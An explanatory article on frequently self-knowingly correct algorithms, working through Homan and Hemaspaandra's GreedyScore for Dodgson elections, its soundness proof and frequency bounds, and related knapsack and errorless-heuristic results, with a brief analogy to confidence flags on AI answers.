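# Frequently self-knowingly correct algorithms and guaranteed accuracy for AI answers flagged as reliable

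## What a frequently self-knowingly correct algorithm guarantees

A frequently self-knowingly correct algorithm flags every answer as "definitely" or "maybe". Every answer flagged "definitely" is correct. An answer flagged "maybe" may be wrong, but the share of inputs that get this flag shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. Christopher Homan and Lane Hemaspaandra introduced the notion in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* (2005). They were working on how to find the winner under an election rule that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) devised in 1876. If a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is true, no fast algorithm can settle every such election. Homan and Hemaspaandra's algorithm is fast, settles almost all elections in which the voters greatly outnumber the candidates, and flags its answers to those elections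 "definitely".

Users of AI systems have a similar need. A language model will answer nearly any question, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Developers have responded with models that decline some questions or report a confidence level. How much a user can rely on such a signal depends on what has been established about it. The voting algorithm is a useful comparison because its guarantee is a theorem.

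Suppose an answerer gets 99% of 10,000 questions right but gives no sign of which answers are wrong. A user who needs every answer to be correct has to check all 10,000 to find the 100 errors. Now suppose another answerer flags 9,400 of its answers "definitely", and no flagged answer can be wrong. The same user has only 600 answers to check. The second answerer may still be less accurate overall. If all 600 unflagged answers were wrong, its accuracy would be 94%. The 99% answerer is better for a spam filter, where one mistake does little harm and nobody will review the doubtful cases. The flag is useful when a single error does serious harm and the doubtful cases can be handled another way, such as by a slower method or a person.

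### Hard problems and easy inputs

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, rates an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the length *n* of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*³. This is the usual formal criterion for a fast algorithm. For many problems, the obvious alternative is to try every possibility, which can take around 2ⁿ steps. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

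NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Checking a given choice is quick, but finding one that works can be hard because *k* variables allow 2ᵏ choices. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and finding Dodgson winners is NP-hard. Most computer scientists expect that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is equivalent to the conjecture P ≠ NP.

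This kind of hardness is about the worst case. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be a tiny minority, and a fast algorithm might even be able to recognise which inputs it answers correctly.

Measuring the size of that minority requires an input distribution, which gives the probability that each input reaches the algorithm. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, under which all inputs of a given size are equally likely. Under a given input distribution, an algorithm's coverage is the probability that it flags its answer "definitely", and its selective error is the probability that an answer with that flag is wrong. An algorithm abstains when it declines to answer or flags its answer "maybe", so its abstention rate is one minus its coverage. In the example above, the flagging answerer has 94% coverage and zero selective error. The other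 answerer in effect flags every answer "definitely", so it has 100% coverage and 1% selective error.

### The definitions

Let *S* be the set of possible inputs, *T* the set of possible answers, and *f* the function that assigns to each input its right answer. The algorithm *A* outputs a pair consisting of an answer from *T* and one of the two flags. Homan and Hemaspaandra call *A* self-knowingly correct for *f* if it never flags a wrong answer as "definitely". In symbols, *f*(*s*) = *t* for every input *s* on which *A* outputs (*t*, "definitely").

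Every answer the algorithm marks "definitely" is guaranteed to be correct, but the definition guarantees nothing about the correctness of answers marked "maybe", which may also be correct. For example, Homan and Hemaspaandra's algorithm computes a numerical score for a candidate. In the conference version of their paper, the number given with a "maybe" was always strictly below the true score, and so always wrong. In the later version, which required no changes to the theorems, the number is what they call a "half-hearted stab", sometimes too high, sometimes too low and sometimes right.

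The definition is also relative to *f*, so a flag that is sound for one function may not be sound for a similar function with the same name. McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko worked independently on Dodgson's rule, but Homan and Hemaspaandra point out that the other group's "Dodgson score" was a slightly different quantity, which lets a candidate tie where Dodgson required a majority. An algorithm could be self-knowingly correct for either score and still give a wrong answer, flagged "definitely", for the other. Soundness therefore depends on first defining the right answer, which is easy for a voting score but much harder for a question in ordinary English.

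For "frequently", Homan and Hemaspaandra take the inputs to be strings over a finite alphabet Σ, usually the two symbols 0 and 1, and write Σⁿ for the set of all strings of length *n*. A self-knowingly correct algorithm *A* is frequently self-knowingly correct if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\|\{x\in\Sigma^n \mid A(x)\in T\times\{\text{"maybe"}\}\}\|}{\|\Sigma^n\|}=0.$$

The numerator counts the strings of length *n* that receive a "maybe", and the denominator counts all strings of length *n*. Each string counts once, so the fraction is the abstention rate under the uniform distribution.

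A stricter variant specifies how quickly the fraction of "maybe" answers must shrink as inputs get longer. Let *h* be a polynomial-time computable function from the natural numbers to the rationals. Then *A* is *h*-frequently self-knowingly correct if the fraction of "maybe" answers on inputs of length *n* is O(*h*(*n*)), meaning that for some constant *c*, it is at most *c* · *h*(*n*) for all sufficiently large *n*. With *h*(*n*) = 1/*n*, doubling the input length halves this bound.

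Homan and Hemaspaandra offered these two formulas at the end of the paper as a "brief definitional suggestion" and left the general theory of frequent self-knowing correctness as an open direction. In their main theorem, "frequent" means whatever frequency the theorem proves. The formulas do not directly fit the paper's own example, because they allow for only one size and an election has two, the number of candidates and the number of voters.

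### Two promises of different kinds

Soundness of the flag must hold for every input in *S*. The definition involves no probability, so a single wrong answer flagged "definitely" means the algorithm is not self-knowingly correct, however rare that input may be. Coverage is an average over inputs, so it is defined only once an input distribution is specified.

The difference matters most when the inputs come from an unexpected source. An opponent who knows exactly how the algorithm works and chooses its inputs to do harm can drive the coverage to zero by picking only inputs that lead to "maybe", but cannot make it give a single false "definitely". For the same reason, the selective error of a self-knowingly correct algorithm is zero under every input distribution that gives it any coverage.

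A low selective error does not imply that the flag is sound. A selective error of zero under one distribution shows only that the flagged answers are correct on inputs that distribution can produce, and an algorithm with an unsound flag can still have a tiny selective error. For example, an algorithm that is wrong on exactly one flagged string of length 100 has a selective error of roughly one in 2¹⁰⁰ under the uniform distribution. Random testing would almost certainly miss that string, but a user could still enter it.

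Much of the theory of fast algorithms for hard problems concerns algorithms that are usually correct but don't indicate which answers are correct. In complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's framework of heuristic polynomial time, for example, an algorithm must be correct with high probability over its inputs but need not mark its correct answers. Homan and Hemaspaandra write that on each specific run one will in general "have no clue" whether the answer is right. The algorithm of McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko has the same limitation. It outputs a correct score on a large portion of elections but doesn't indicate which ones. According to Homan and Hemaspaandra, if that algorithm were adjusted for the difference in how the two algorithms treat ties, its score would equal theirs whenever theirs is flagged "definitely". Users of both algorithms would then have the same correct score,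 but only users of Homan and Hemaspaandra's would have a guarantee that it was correct.

### What the definition lets through

Some odd algorithms satisfy these definitions, and they help to show what else a user should ask for.

An algorithm that outputs "maybe" on every input is self-knowingly correct, because it never wrongly outputs "definitely". But it is useless to a user because it has no coverage. Exhaustive search is self-knowingly correct with full coverage for any problem that a search can settle, since it can flag every answer after trying all the possibilities. Neither definition mentions running time, so Homan and Hemaspaandra's result would be trivial without their separate proof that their algorithm runs in polynomial time.

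An algorithm can also meet the "frequently" condition without deciding any of the inputs that make a problem hard. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of a problem that no algorithm can solve completely, however long it runs, but that has a fast, frequently self-knowingly correct algorithm. The example is based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer for every program. Program number *n* is encoded as a string of *n* zeros, and the task is to decide whether a given string of 0s and 1s encodes a program that stops. The algorithm answers "definitely no" for any string that contains a 1, which is always correct, and "maybe" for the one string of each length that is all zeros. The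 share of "maybe" answers at length *n* is therefore 1 in 2ⁿ, which is already less than one in a million at length 20 and easily small enough to meet the definition.

The trick works for any problem if one can choose how the inputs are encoded. Suppose instances are strings of length *k*, and each is encoded by appending *k* zeros. Only one in 2ᵏ strings of length 2*k* then encodes an instance. An algorithm can answer "not an instance" with the flag "definitely" on all the others and output "maybe" on every real instance, and its coverage still tends to 100% as *k* grows. Homan and Hemaspaandra noted that the probabilities in their definition "may be quite encoding dependent". Their main theorem avoids this problem by counting elections instead of strings. A coverage figure is therefore informative only if the underlying distribution gives most of its probability to questions that somebody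 wants answered.

Homan and Hemaspaandra put "know" in quotation marks when they apply it to an algorithm, and rightly so, because the definition concerns only which outputs go with which inputs. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in correspondence with Leonhard Euler, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider a one-line program that takes any such number and, without examining it, answers "yes, definitely" when asked whether it is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, that program would have been self-knowingly correct in 1742, with full coverage, when nobody had a proof. It contains nothing that resembles knowledge, and nobody then would have had good reason to trust its flag.

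Users therefore need a reason beyond the flag itself to trust it. For Homan and Hemaspaandra's algorithm, that reason is a proof, which anyone can read, that the algorithm attaches "definitely" only to correct answers. The proof covers the algorithm as written, so a programming error or a faulty machine could still produce a false "definitely". As a partial remedy, Homan and Hemaspaandra mention requiring a transcript of each run, which a second program could check in polynomial time to confirm that a "definitely" rests on a valid argument.

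### A limit is not a number

Proving that an algorithm meets both definitions does not show how often it will answer "maybe" on inputs of a practical size. A limit of zero describes what happens as *n* grows without end and implies nothing about any particular *n*. An algorithm could output "maybe" on every input shorter than a million symbols and "definitely" on all others, and the limit would still be zero. Convergence can also be slow. If the share of "maybe" answers were 1/log₂ log₂ *n*, it would tend to zero but still be a quarter for inputs of 65,536 bits and a fifth for inputs of about four billion bits.

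Stating a rate is of limited help, because O-notation leaves out both the constant and the length from which the bound holds. A share that is O(1/*n*) might be at most 1/*n*, or at most 1,000,000/*n*. At *n* = 1,000, the first bound is 0.1 per cent and the second is 1,000, which does not restrict a fraction.

To learn anything about inputs of a given size, one needs an explicit bound with every constant written out. Homan and Hemaspaandra supply one for their voting problem. If an election with *m* candidates and *n* voters is uniformly random, the probability that their algorithm outputs "maybe" for even one of the candidates is less than

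$$2(m^2-m)\,e^{-n/(8m^2)}.$$

For 10 candidates and 10,000 voters, the bound is about 0.0007, or seven elections in 10,000. For 10 candidates and 1,000 voters, it is about 52. Since a probability is at most 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for elections of that size, though the algorithm may still do well on them. Because the bound is explicit, users can calculate when it is informative.

How small the share of "maybe" answers must be depends on how they are handled. The natural plan is to run a slow, exact method on each one. Suppose the share is 1/*n* and the slow method takes 2ⁿ steps. The average running time is then at least 2ⁿ/*n* steps per input, a 29-digit number when *n* = 100, and nearly all of that time is spent on the "maybe" cases. Erdélyi and colleagues make essentially this calculation for a related model of voting problems. They conclude that if the share of hard cases shrinks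 only like one over a polynomial, it is far too large for the average running time to be polynomial, at least if brute force is the only recourse.

### A forerunner from 1984

Fast algorithms that certify their own correct answers existed before the term "frequently self-knowingly correct". Goldberg and Marchetti-Spaccamela (1984), in *On Finding the Exact Solution of a Zero-One Knapsack Problem*, presented one that they called "self checking". In the knapsack problem, each item has a profit and a weight, and the task is to choose the items that bring the largest total profit without exceeding the knapsack's weight capacity. It is another problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm for the worst case.

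A flag is possible because an upper limit on the profit is easy to compute. Beier and Vöcking's *Probabilistic Analysis of Knapsack Core Algorithms* explains the method, which begins by allowing fractions of items. The best fractional packing takes items in decreasing order of profit per unit of weight until the next one no longer fits, then cuts that item to size. Every packing of whole items is also a permitted fractional packing, so none can bring more profit than the best fractional one. A small example with a capacity of 50 shows the remaining steps.

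| Item | Profit | Weight | Profit per unit of weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 120 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 35 |

The fractional packing takes A, B and two thirds of C, for a profit of 240. Item C, the one that had to be cut, has a profit of 4 per unit of weight. The loss of an item is the difference between its profit and its weight times this rate. Goldberg and Marchetti-Spaccamela proved that the profit of a packing of whole items falls short of the fractional profit by exactly the unused capacity times the same rate, plus the losses of all items on which the two packings differ. The fractional packing leaves out D, which has a loss of 35, so any packing of whole items that includes D has a profit of at most 240 − 35 = 205.

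An algorithm can use this to search only a small "core" of items. FastCore 1, the simplest of Beier and Vöcking's own algorithms, fixes a width in advance, tries combinations of the items whose loss is within that width, and leaves the other items as they are in the fractional packing. If the best result is within the same width of the fractional profit, it is proven optimal. Otherwise the algorithm outputs "failure". With a width of 20, the core is A, B and C, and the best combination is B with C, at 220. This is within 20 of the fractional profit of 240, so no choice about D could improve on it, and the algorithm can flag 220 "definitely".

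With a width of 10, only C is in the core. A and B stay in the knapsack, C no longer fits beside them, and the best result is 160. This is 80 short of the fractional profit, so the algorithm reports failure, and 160 is in fact not optimal. With the capacity cut to 35 and the width still 10, the fractional profit drops to 180 and the best result is again A with B at 160. The gap is still too wide for a proof, but this time 160 is optimal. Beier and Vöcking remark on such cases, in which the algorithm has found the best packing and "only the proof of optimality is missing". A user who gets a "maybe" therefore can't tell whether the answer is optimal.

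How often the proof succeeds again depends on the input distribution. Goldberg and Marchetti-Spaccamela assumed items with random profits and weights. For every positive number ε, they constructed a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time and finds a provably optimal packing with probability at least 1 − ε. According to Beier and Vöcking, the exponent of *n* in the running-time bound is at least a large three-digit number, and it grows as ε shrinks. The construction also gives a separate algorithm for each ε, whereas the later definition of "frequently" requires a single algorithm whose rate of abstention goes to zero as the inputs grow. FastCore 1 comes closer to meeting that definition, because its probability of failure on uniformly random items falls as an inverse power of the number of items. Its expected running time on such items is almost linear.

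Homan and Hemaspaandra call the 1984 algorithm an especially interesting predecessor and point to two differences. The running time of their own algorithm does not depend on how much certainty the user wants, and soundness is harder to guarantee for the problem it solves. For a problem such as satisfiability, soundness takes almost no extra work, because one can run a fast checker on each assignment proposed by any guesser, however unreliable, and flag only those that pass. They put knapsack in this group, as a search for NP certificates. This is fair for finding a packing worth at least some target, but showing that no packing does better also requires the fractional limit. For Dodgson elections, no fast checker is available to filter the answers afterwards, since even the claim that a given candidate has won does not appear to have short certificates. The justification for the flag therefore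 had to come from how the algorithm computes its answer.

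## A worked example: finding the winner of a Dodgson election

Dodgson's rule builds on a test that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in 1785. A candidate is a Condorcet winner if, for each rival, a strict majority of voters prefer the candidate to that rival.

Suppose nine voters rank three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, from least to most preferred, so a voter who casts (*c*, *b*, *a*) likes *a* best. Four voters cast (*c*, *b*, *a*), three cast (*a*, *b*, *c*) and two cast (*a*, *c*, *b*). Five voters prefer *b* to *a*, and six prefer *b* to *c*, so *b* is the Condorcet winner. Homan and Hemaspaandra use these proportions to show that familiar voting rules can pick someone else. Under plurality rule, *a* wins with four first-place votes. Instant-runoff voting eliminates *b*, who has the fewest first-place votes, and *b*'s two votes then go to *c*, who wins five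 to four.

Some elections have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters cast (*a*, *b*, *c*), three cast (*b*, *c*, *a*) and three cast (*c*, *a*, *b*), with each vote listing the candidates from least to most preferred. Then six of the nine prefer *b* to *a*, six prefer *c* to *b*, and six prefer *a* to *c*, so each candidate loses to one of the others.

In an 1876 pamphlet, Dodgson proposed electing whoever comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe note in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that he was almost certainly unfamiliar with Condorcet's work. Dodgson measured closeness in swaps, each of which exchanges two adjacent candidates on one ballot. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps, across all ballots, that would make that candidate a Condorcet winner. The candidate with the lowest score wins, and ties are possible. A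 Condorcet winner has a score of 0 and always wins.

### Why the winner is hard to find

A candidate can move above a distant rival on a ballot only by first swapping places with everyone in between. Some of those swaps may help against other rivals, but some may be wasted on rivals the candidate already beats. The best choice on one ballot therefore depends on the choices made on the others, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

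Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a candidate's score is at most a given number *k*. Hemaspaandra and colleagues gave another proof, which shows where the difficulty comes from. They started from three-dimensional matching, a known NP-complete problem. Given three groups of *q* items and a list of permitted triples, each with one item from every group, the problem is to decide whether some *q* of the triples cover every item exactly once.

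They turned each such puzzle into an election. Every item becomes a candidate, and there is one more candidate, *x*, whose score is in question. Each permitted triple becomes a voter who ranks the other items highest, followed by a "separator" candidate, the triple's three items, and then *x*. Another group of voters, numbering one fewer than the triples, puts *x* first, so every item leads *x* by exactly one vote. To become a Condorcet winner, *x* must gain a vote against each of the 3*q* items. Each swap gains a vote against only one candidate, so the score is at least 3*q*.

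A score of exactly 3*q* leaves no swaps for passing a separator, so *x* can rise at most three places on each triple's ballot. It has to pass the items from the first two groups to reach the one from the third. Since *x* must pass *q* different items from the third group, it has to rise three places on exactly *q* ballots, and the triples on those ballots must cover every item once. If no such selection exists, the score is 3*q* + 1, which *x* can achieve by rising to the top of a single ballot. Anyone who could compute this score quickly could therefore solve the matching puzzle quickly.

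Finding the winner is harder still, because it requires comparing scores. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that it is complete for a class called parallel access to NP. A problem belongs to this class if a polynomial-time algorithm could solve it with a single batch of NP questions, all written before any answer comes back. Finding a Dodgson winner belongs to the class because no score can exceed the number of voters times one less than the number of candidates. The batch can therefore include, for every candidate and every possible *k*, the question of whether that candidate's score is at most *k*. With 100 voters and four candidates, this takes at most 1,200 questions, and the answers determine all four scores.

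"Complete" also means that every other problem in the class reduces to this one. To prove that, Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed how to build an election whose score is the sum of the scores in several smaller elections, and how to merge two elections so that their scores can be compared. They used these constructions to encode a problem already known to be hard for the class, which is to decide whether a list of matching puzzles, with all the solvable ones first, contains an odd number of solvable ones.

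Finding the winner is hard only when the number of candidates can grow. For any fixed number of candidates, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave a polynomial-time algorithm, though the power of *n* in its running time grows exponentially with that number. General optimisation software can also find exact scores for many elections. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) reports running times, in seconds, for an integer-programming method on elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. Such methods are a natural fallback when a fast algorithm outputs "maybe".

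### GreedyScore

Homan and Hemaspaandra's algorithm for computing a score, GreedyScore, sidesteps the interaction between rivals by considering at most one swap per ballot. To score a candidate *x*, it goes through the ballots once and computes two numbers for each rival *y*:

- Deficit[*y*] is the number of voters who prefer *y* to *x*, minus the number who prefer *x* to *y*.
- Swaps[*y*] is the number of voters who rank *y* immediately above *x*.

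If 17 voters prefer *y* and 3 prefer *x*, the deficit is 14. Each swap of *x* with *y* moves one vote from *y* to *x*, which lowers the deficit by two. Seven swaps would produce a tie, so *x* needs eight. In general, a deficit of zero or more requires ⌊Deficit[*y*]/2⌋ + 1 swaps, where the brackets mean rounding down. A negative deficit requires none, since *x* already beats *y*.

GreedyScore flags its answer "definitely" if Deficit[*y*] < 2 × Swaps[*y*] for every rival *y*. The score it outputs is then

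$$\sum_{y:\ \text{Deficit}[y]\ge 0}\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\text{Deficit}[y]}{2}\right\rfloor+1\right).$$

If any rival fails the test, the flag is "maybe", and the algorithm adds one to the sum for each rival that failed.

In the nine-voter election with no Condorcet winner, the computation for *a* runs as follows.

| Rival of *a* | Prefer the rival | Prefer *a* | Deficit | Swaps | Deficit < 2 × Swaps? | Swaps needed |
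|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes, 3 < 12 | 2 |
| *c* | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 | Yes, −3 < 0 | 0 |

The output for *a* is (2, "definitely"). The score of 2 can be reached by changing two of the (*a*, *b*, *c*) ballots to (*b*, *a*, *c*). Then *a* beats *b* by five to four and still beats *c* by six to three. The candidates' positions in the cycle are symmetric, so *b* and *c* also get (2, "definitely"), and all three tie.

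### Why a "definitely" is always right

The proof must show that the score GreedyScore flags "definitely" is achievable and that no smaller number of swaps is enough. Both parts use the fact that swapping *x* with the candidate immediately above changes *x*'s deficit against that candidate by two and does not change *x*'s standing against anyone else.

For any rival *y* with a deficit of zero or more, the "definitely" flag means that Deficit[*y*] is less than twice Swaps[*y*]. Both are whole numbers, so Swaps[*y*] is at least ⌊Deficit[*y*]/2⌋ + 1, and enough voters rank *y* immediately above *x* to make every swap needed against *y*. Only one candidate can be immediately above *x* on a ballot, so swaps against different rivals use different ballots. All the swaps can therefore be made together, which makes *x* a Condorcet winner, and their total is the score in the formula.

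Fewer swaps would not be enough. A swap affects *x*'s contests only if it involves *x*, and then it changes the deficit against only one rival. With a smaller total, *x* would be swapped fewer than ⌊Deficit/2⌋ + 1 times with at least one rival whose deficit started at zero or more. That deficit would still be zero or more, so *x* would not be a Condorcet winner.

The argument holds however the voters chose their ballots, so the flag is sound on every election. The part that rules out a smaller total doesn't depend on the flag, so the sum in the formula is a lower bound on the true score even when the output is "maybe".

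### When the algorithm abstains

Homan and Hemaspaandra describe a 100-voter election with five different ballots, each cast by twenty voters: (*d*, *a*, *b*, *c*), (*b*, *a*, *d*, *c*), (*c*, *d*, *a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*, *d*, *a*) and (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*). GreedyScore computes these numbers for *a*.

| Rival of *a* | Prefer the rival | Prefer *a* | Deficit | Swaps | Deficit < 2 × Swaps? | Swaps needed |
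|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | Yes, 20 < 120 | 11 |
| *c* | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | No, 20 > 0 | 11 |
| *d* | 40 | 60 | −20 | 20 | Yes, −20 < 40 | 0 |

No voter ranks *c* immediately above *a*, so *c* fails the test. *a* needs 11 swaps in each of the two contests it is losing, and the failed test adds one, so GreedyScore returns (23, "maybe"). The true score is 22. On 11 of the (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) ballots, *a* can pass *b* and then *c*, giving (*b*, *c*, *a*, *d*). Each of these 22 swaps gains a vote that *a* needs. GreedyScore misses this solution because the solution uses two swaps on the same ballot.

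The test can be simplified. Let *S* be the number of voters who rank *y* immediately above *x*, *R* the number who rank *y* above *x* with somebody in between, and *B* the number who rank *y* below *x*. The deficit, *S* + *R* − *B*, is less than 2*S* exactly when *R* < *S* + *B*, that is, when *R* is less than half of all the voters. GreedyScore therefore outputs "definitely" exactly when moving *x* up one place on every ballot where it is not already first would make *x* a Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter election, 60 voters rank *c* above *a* with somebody in between, so *c* would still beat *a* after such a move.

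Elections built from matching puzzles always fail this test, so GreedyScore outputs "maybe" for *x* whether or not the puzzle has a solution. They fail because the triples' voters are a majority and all rank every item above *x*, and an item from the third group is never immediately above *x*.

The number that comes with a "maybe" can also be too low. Suppose three voters cast (*r*, *s*, *x*, *p*, *q*, *y*), (*p*, *q*, *x*, *r*, *s*, *y*) and (*y*, *p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, *x*). Candidate *x* loses only to *y*, by two votes to one. GreedyScore outputs (2, "maybe"), but *x* has to pass two other candidates before it can pass *y* on either of the first two ballots, so the true score is 3. If *q* and *s* withdraw, the output is still (2, "maybe"), but the true score is now 2.

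### From scores to winners

GreedyWinner tests whether a given candidate has won. It runs GreedyScore on every candidate and answers "yes" if no one scores lower than the given candidate, and "no" otherwise. It flags the answer "definitely" only if every score has that flag. An answer with this flag is always correct because it comes from comparing correct scores. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, GreedyScore takes a number of basic steps proportional to *nm*, and GreedyWinner a number proportional to *nm*², so both run in polynomial time.

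In the nine-voter election, GreedyWinner outputs ("yes", "definitely") for all three candidates. In the 100-voter election, two scores have the flag "maybe".

| Candidate | GreedyScore output | True score |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 23, "maybe" | 22 |
| *b* | 43, "maybe" | 42 |
| *c* | 11, "definitely" | 11 |
| *d* | 11, "definitely" | 11 |

GreedyWinner therefore outputs "maybe" for all four candidates, although its answers are all correct, with *c* and *d* tied for first place. The sum in the formula is a lower limit on every score, so *a* needs at least 22 swaps and *b* at least 42, and neither can match a proven score of 11. An algorithm that tracked these lower limits could soundly flag all four answers "definitely", so two algorithms with sound flags for the same problem can differ in coverage.

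### How often the flag is "definitely"

To bound how often the algorithm outputs "maybe", Homan and Hemaspaandra assume that each of the *n* voters independently picks a ranking of the *m* candidates uniformly at random. Social choice theorists call this the Impartial Culture assumption.

Half of all possible rankings put a rival *y* above candidate *x*, so about *n*/2 voters will prefer *y*, and *x*'s deficit will usually be small compared with *n*. To count the rankings with *y* immediately above *x*, one can treat the two as a single candidate. This leaves (*m* − 1)! rankings out of *m*!, or one in *m*, so about *n*/*m* voters can each provide a swap that moves *x* above *y*. With many voters, there should be comfortably more of these swaps than *x* needs.

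The proof allows each count to miss its expected value by *n*/(4*m*). Suppose at most *n*/2 + *n*/(4*m*) voters prefer *y* to *x*, and at least 3*n*/(4*m*) rank *y* immediately above *x*. The deficit is then at most *n*/(2*m*), and twice the number of swaps is at least 3*n*/(2*m*), three times that bound, so the rival passes the test.

A Chernoff bound limits the probability that a count of independent events strays far from its expected value. In the version used here, the probability of a miss greater than *t* in a given direction is less than e^(−2*t*²/*n*). Setting *t* = *n*/(4*m*) gives e^(−*n*/(8*m*²)) for each of the two counts. The last step is a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one bad event is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. There are *m*² − *m* ways to choose a candidate and a rival, with two possible bad events for each. Adding these up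 gives the previous section's bound on the probability that GreedyWinner outputs "maybe" for any candidate:

$$2(m^2-m)\,e^{-n/(8m^2)}.$$

For five candidates this is 40e^(−*n*/200), which is about 0.27 with 1,000 voters and 0.0018 with 2,000. With 85 voters it is about 26, so it gives no information. The number of voters needed for a useful bound rises steeply with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Voters needed for a bound below 1 | Voters needed for a bound below 1% |
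|---|---|---|
| 3 | 179 | 511 |
| 5 | 738 | 1,659 |
| 10 | 4,155 | 7,839 |
| 20 | 21,227 | 35,964 |

The bound tends to zero as long as the number of voters grows like a power of the number of candidates, *m*, with an exponent greater than 2, such as *m*³. The number of candidates can therefore grow along with the number of voters. This matters because an exact polynomial-time algorithm already exists for any fixed number of candidates, which makes an algorithm that sometimes abstains less of an achievement in that case.

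### Proved and observed frequency

McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko (2006) independently reached a similar result in *Approximability of Dodgson's Rule*. Their rule, DodgsonQuick, scores a candidate by halving each rival's lead over that candidate, rounding up, and adding the results. It uses only the margins of the head-to-head contests, whereas GreedyScore also uses information about who is ranked immediately above whom. They chose a simpler rule because it is easier to study and to compare with others. In 1,000,000 random elections with 85 voters and five candidates, DodgsonQuick picked the right winner every time.

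Their score treats ties differently from Dodgson's, but this experiment has an odd number of voters, so no head-to-head contest can tie and the two definitions agree. The experiment is therefore a fair test of Dodgson's own rule, at a size where Homan and Hemaspaandra's bound gives no information.

If the 1,000,000 elections are independent draws, a run with no errors supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that DodgsonQuick picks the wrong winner in fewer than about three per million random elections of that size. This is strong evidence about frequency, but unlike a proof, it covers only one number of voters and candidates. The test also required the true winner of every election, which exact methods can find for five candidates but may not be able to find for many more. And because DodgsonQuick attaches no flag, a user can't tell whether it has picked the wrong winner in a particular election.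 In the three-voter election with six candidates, for instance, it gives *x* a score of 1, when the true score is 3.

McCabe-Dansted and colleagues proved that DodgsonQuick's probability of error shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Their proof holds the number of candidates fixed and does not specify the constants in the exponent, so it gives no figure for 85 voters either.

The silence of Homan and Hemaspaandra's bound at 85 voters reflects a loose estimate in the proof and implies nothing bad about the algorithm. The simpler form of GreedyScore's test allows a tighter estimate. A rival fails only if at least half the voters rank that rival above the candidate with somebody in between, and the expected share of such voters is 1/2 − 1/*m*. Applying the same Chernoff bound to this one count, with a miss of *n*/*m*, shows that the probability of any "maybe" is at most

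$$(m^2-m)\,e^{-2n/m^2}.$$

With 85 voters and five candidates, the bound is about 0.022. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities instead of using the Chernoff bound lowers it to about 0.0011. GreedyWinner therefore flags all its answers "definitely" in at least 99.8% of random elections of the size McCabe-Dansted and colleagues tested. This figure can be calculated without running an experiment.

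The experiment measured how often the algorithm found the correct winner, while the calculation measures how often every score in an election passes the test. An algorithm can be right far more often than it can show that it is right, as GreedyWinner was in the 100-voter election.

A flag would have been easy to add to DodgsonQuick. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues proved that its score never exceeds the true one, and that the two are equal whenever enough voters rank each rival immediately above the candidate. They point out that this condition is quick to check, and they use it in another algorithm, which returns the DodgsonQuick score if the condition holds and otherwise runs the exact method of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. For a fixed number of candidates, and with the input given as a count of each type of ballot, that algorithm's expected running time grows only with the logarithm of the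 number of voters. Homan and Hemaspaandra remark that DodgsonQuick with an explicit flag would be almost identical to GreedyScore, so the two differ mostly in whether the user sees the result of the check.

All these frequencies, both proved and observed, are for uniformly random ballots. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues acknowledge that most electorates do not vote this way, and *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) shows that DodgsonQuick does not converge to Dodgson's rule under another standard model of random votes.

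In an undergraduate project for one of Homan and Hemaspaandra's courses, G. Goldstein, D. Berlin, K. Osipov and N. Rutar designed a greedy algorithm for Dodgson elections that also had a sound flag, and found in experiments that it often succeeded. Homan and Hemaspaandra then set out to prove that a greedy algorithm would often succeed, and found that a simpler one was enough for their theorem.

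## Related notions and the limits on how often an algorithm can be certain

Complexity theorists had studied algorithms that abstain instead of erring, which they call errorless heuristics, for about two decades before the Dodgson result. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines an errorless heuristic for a yes-or-no problem whose inputs of size *n* come from a distribution *D*ₙ. On every input that *D*ₙ can produce, the algorithm must output either the right answer or a failure symbol, and it may fail with probability at most δ(*n*). An error-prone heuristic always outputs an answer, which may be wrong with probability at most δ(*n*).

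If one reads the failure symbol as "maybe", a fast errorless heuristic is almost the same as a fast self-knowingly correct algorithm. The difference is that an errorless heuristic is allowed to answer wrongly on inputs to which *D*ₙ gives probability zero, while a self-knowingly correct algorithm is not. This difference disappears under the uniform distribution, which can produce every string.

### Right answers without evidence

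Any errorless heuristic becomes an error-prone one if it outputs an arbitrary answer wherever it would have failed. Converting an error-prone heuristic into an errorless one can be much harder, for reasons that random graphs illustrate.

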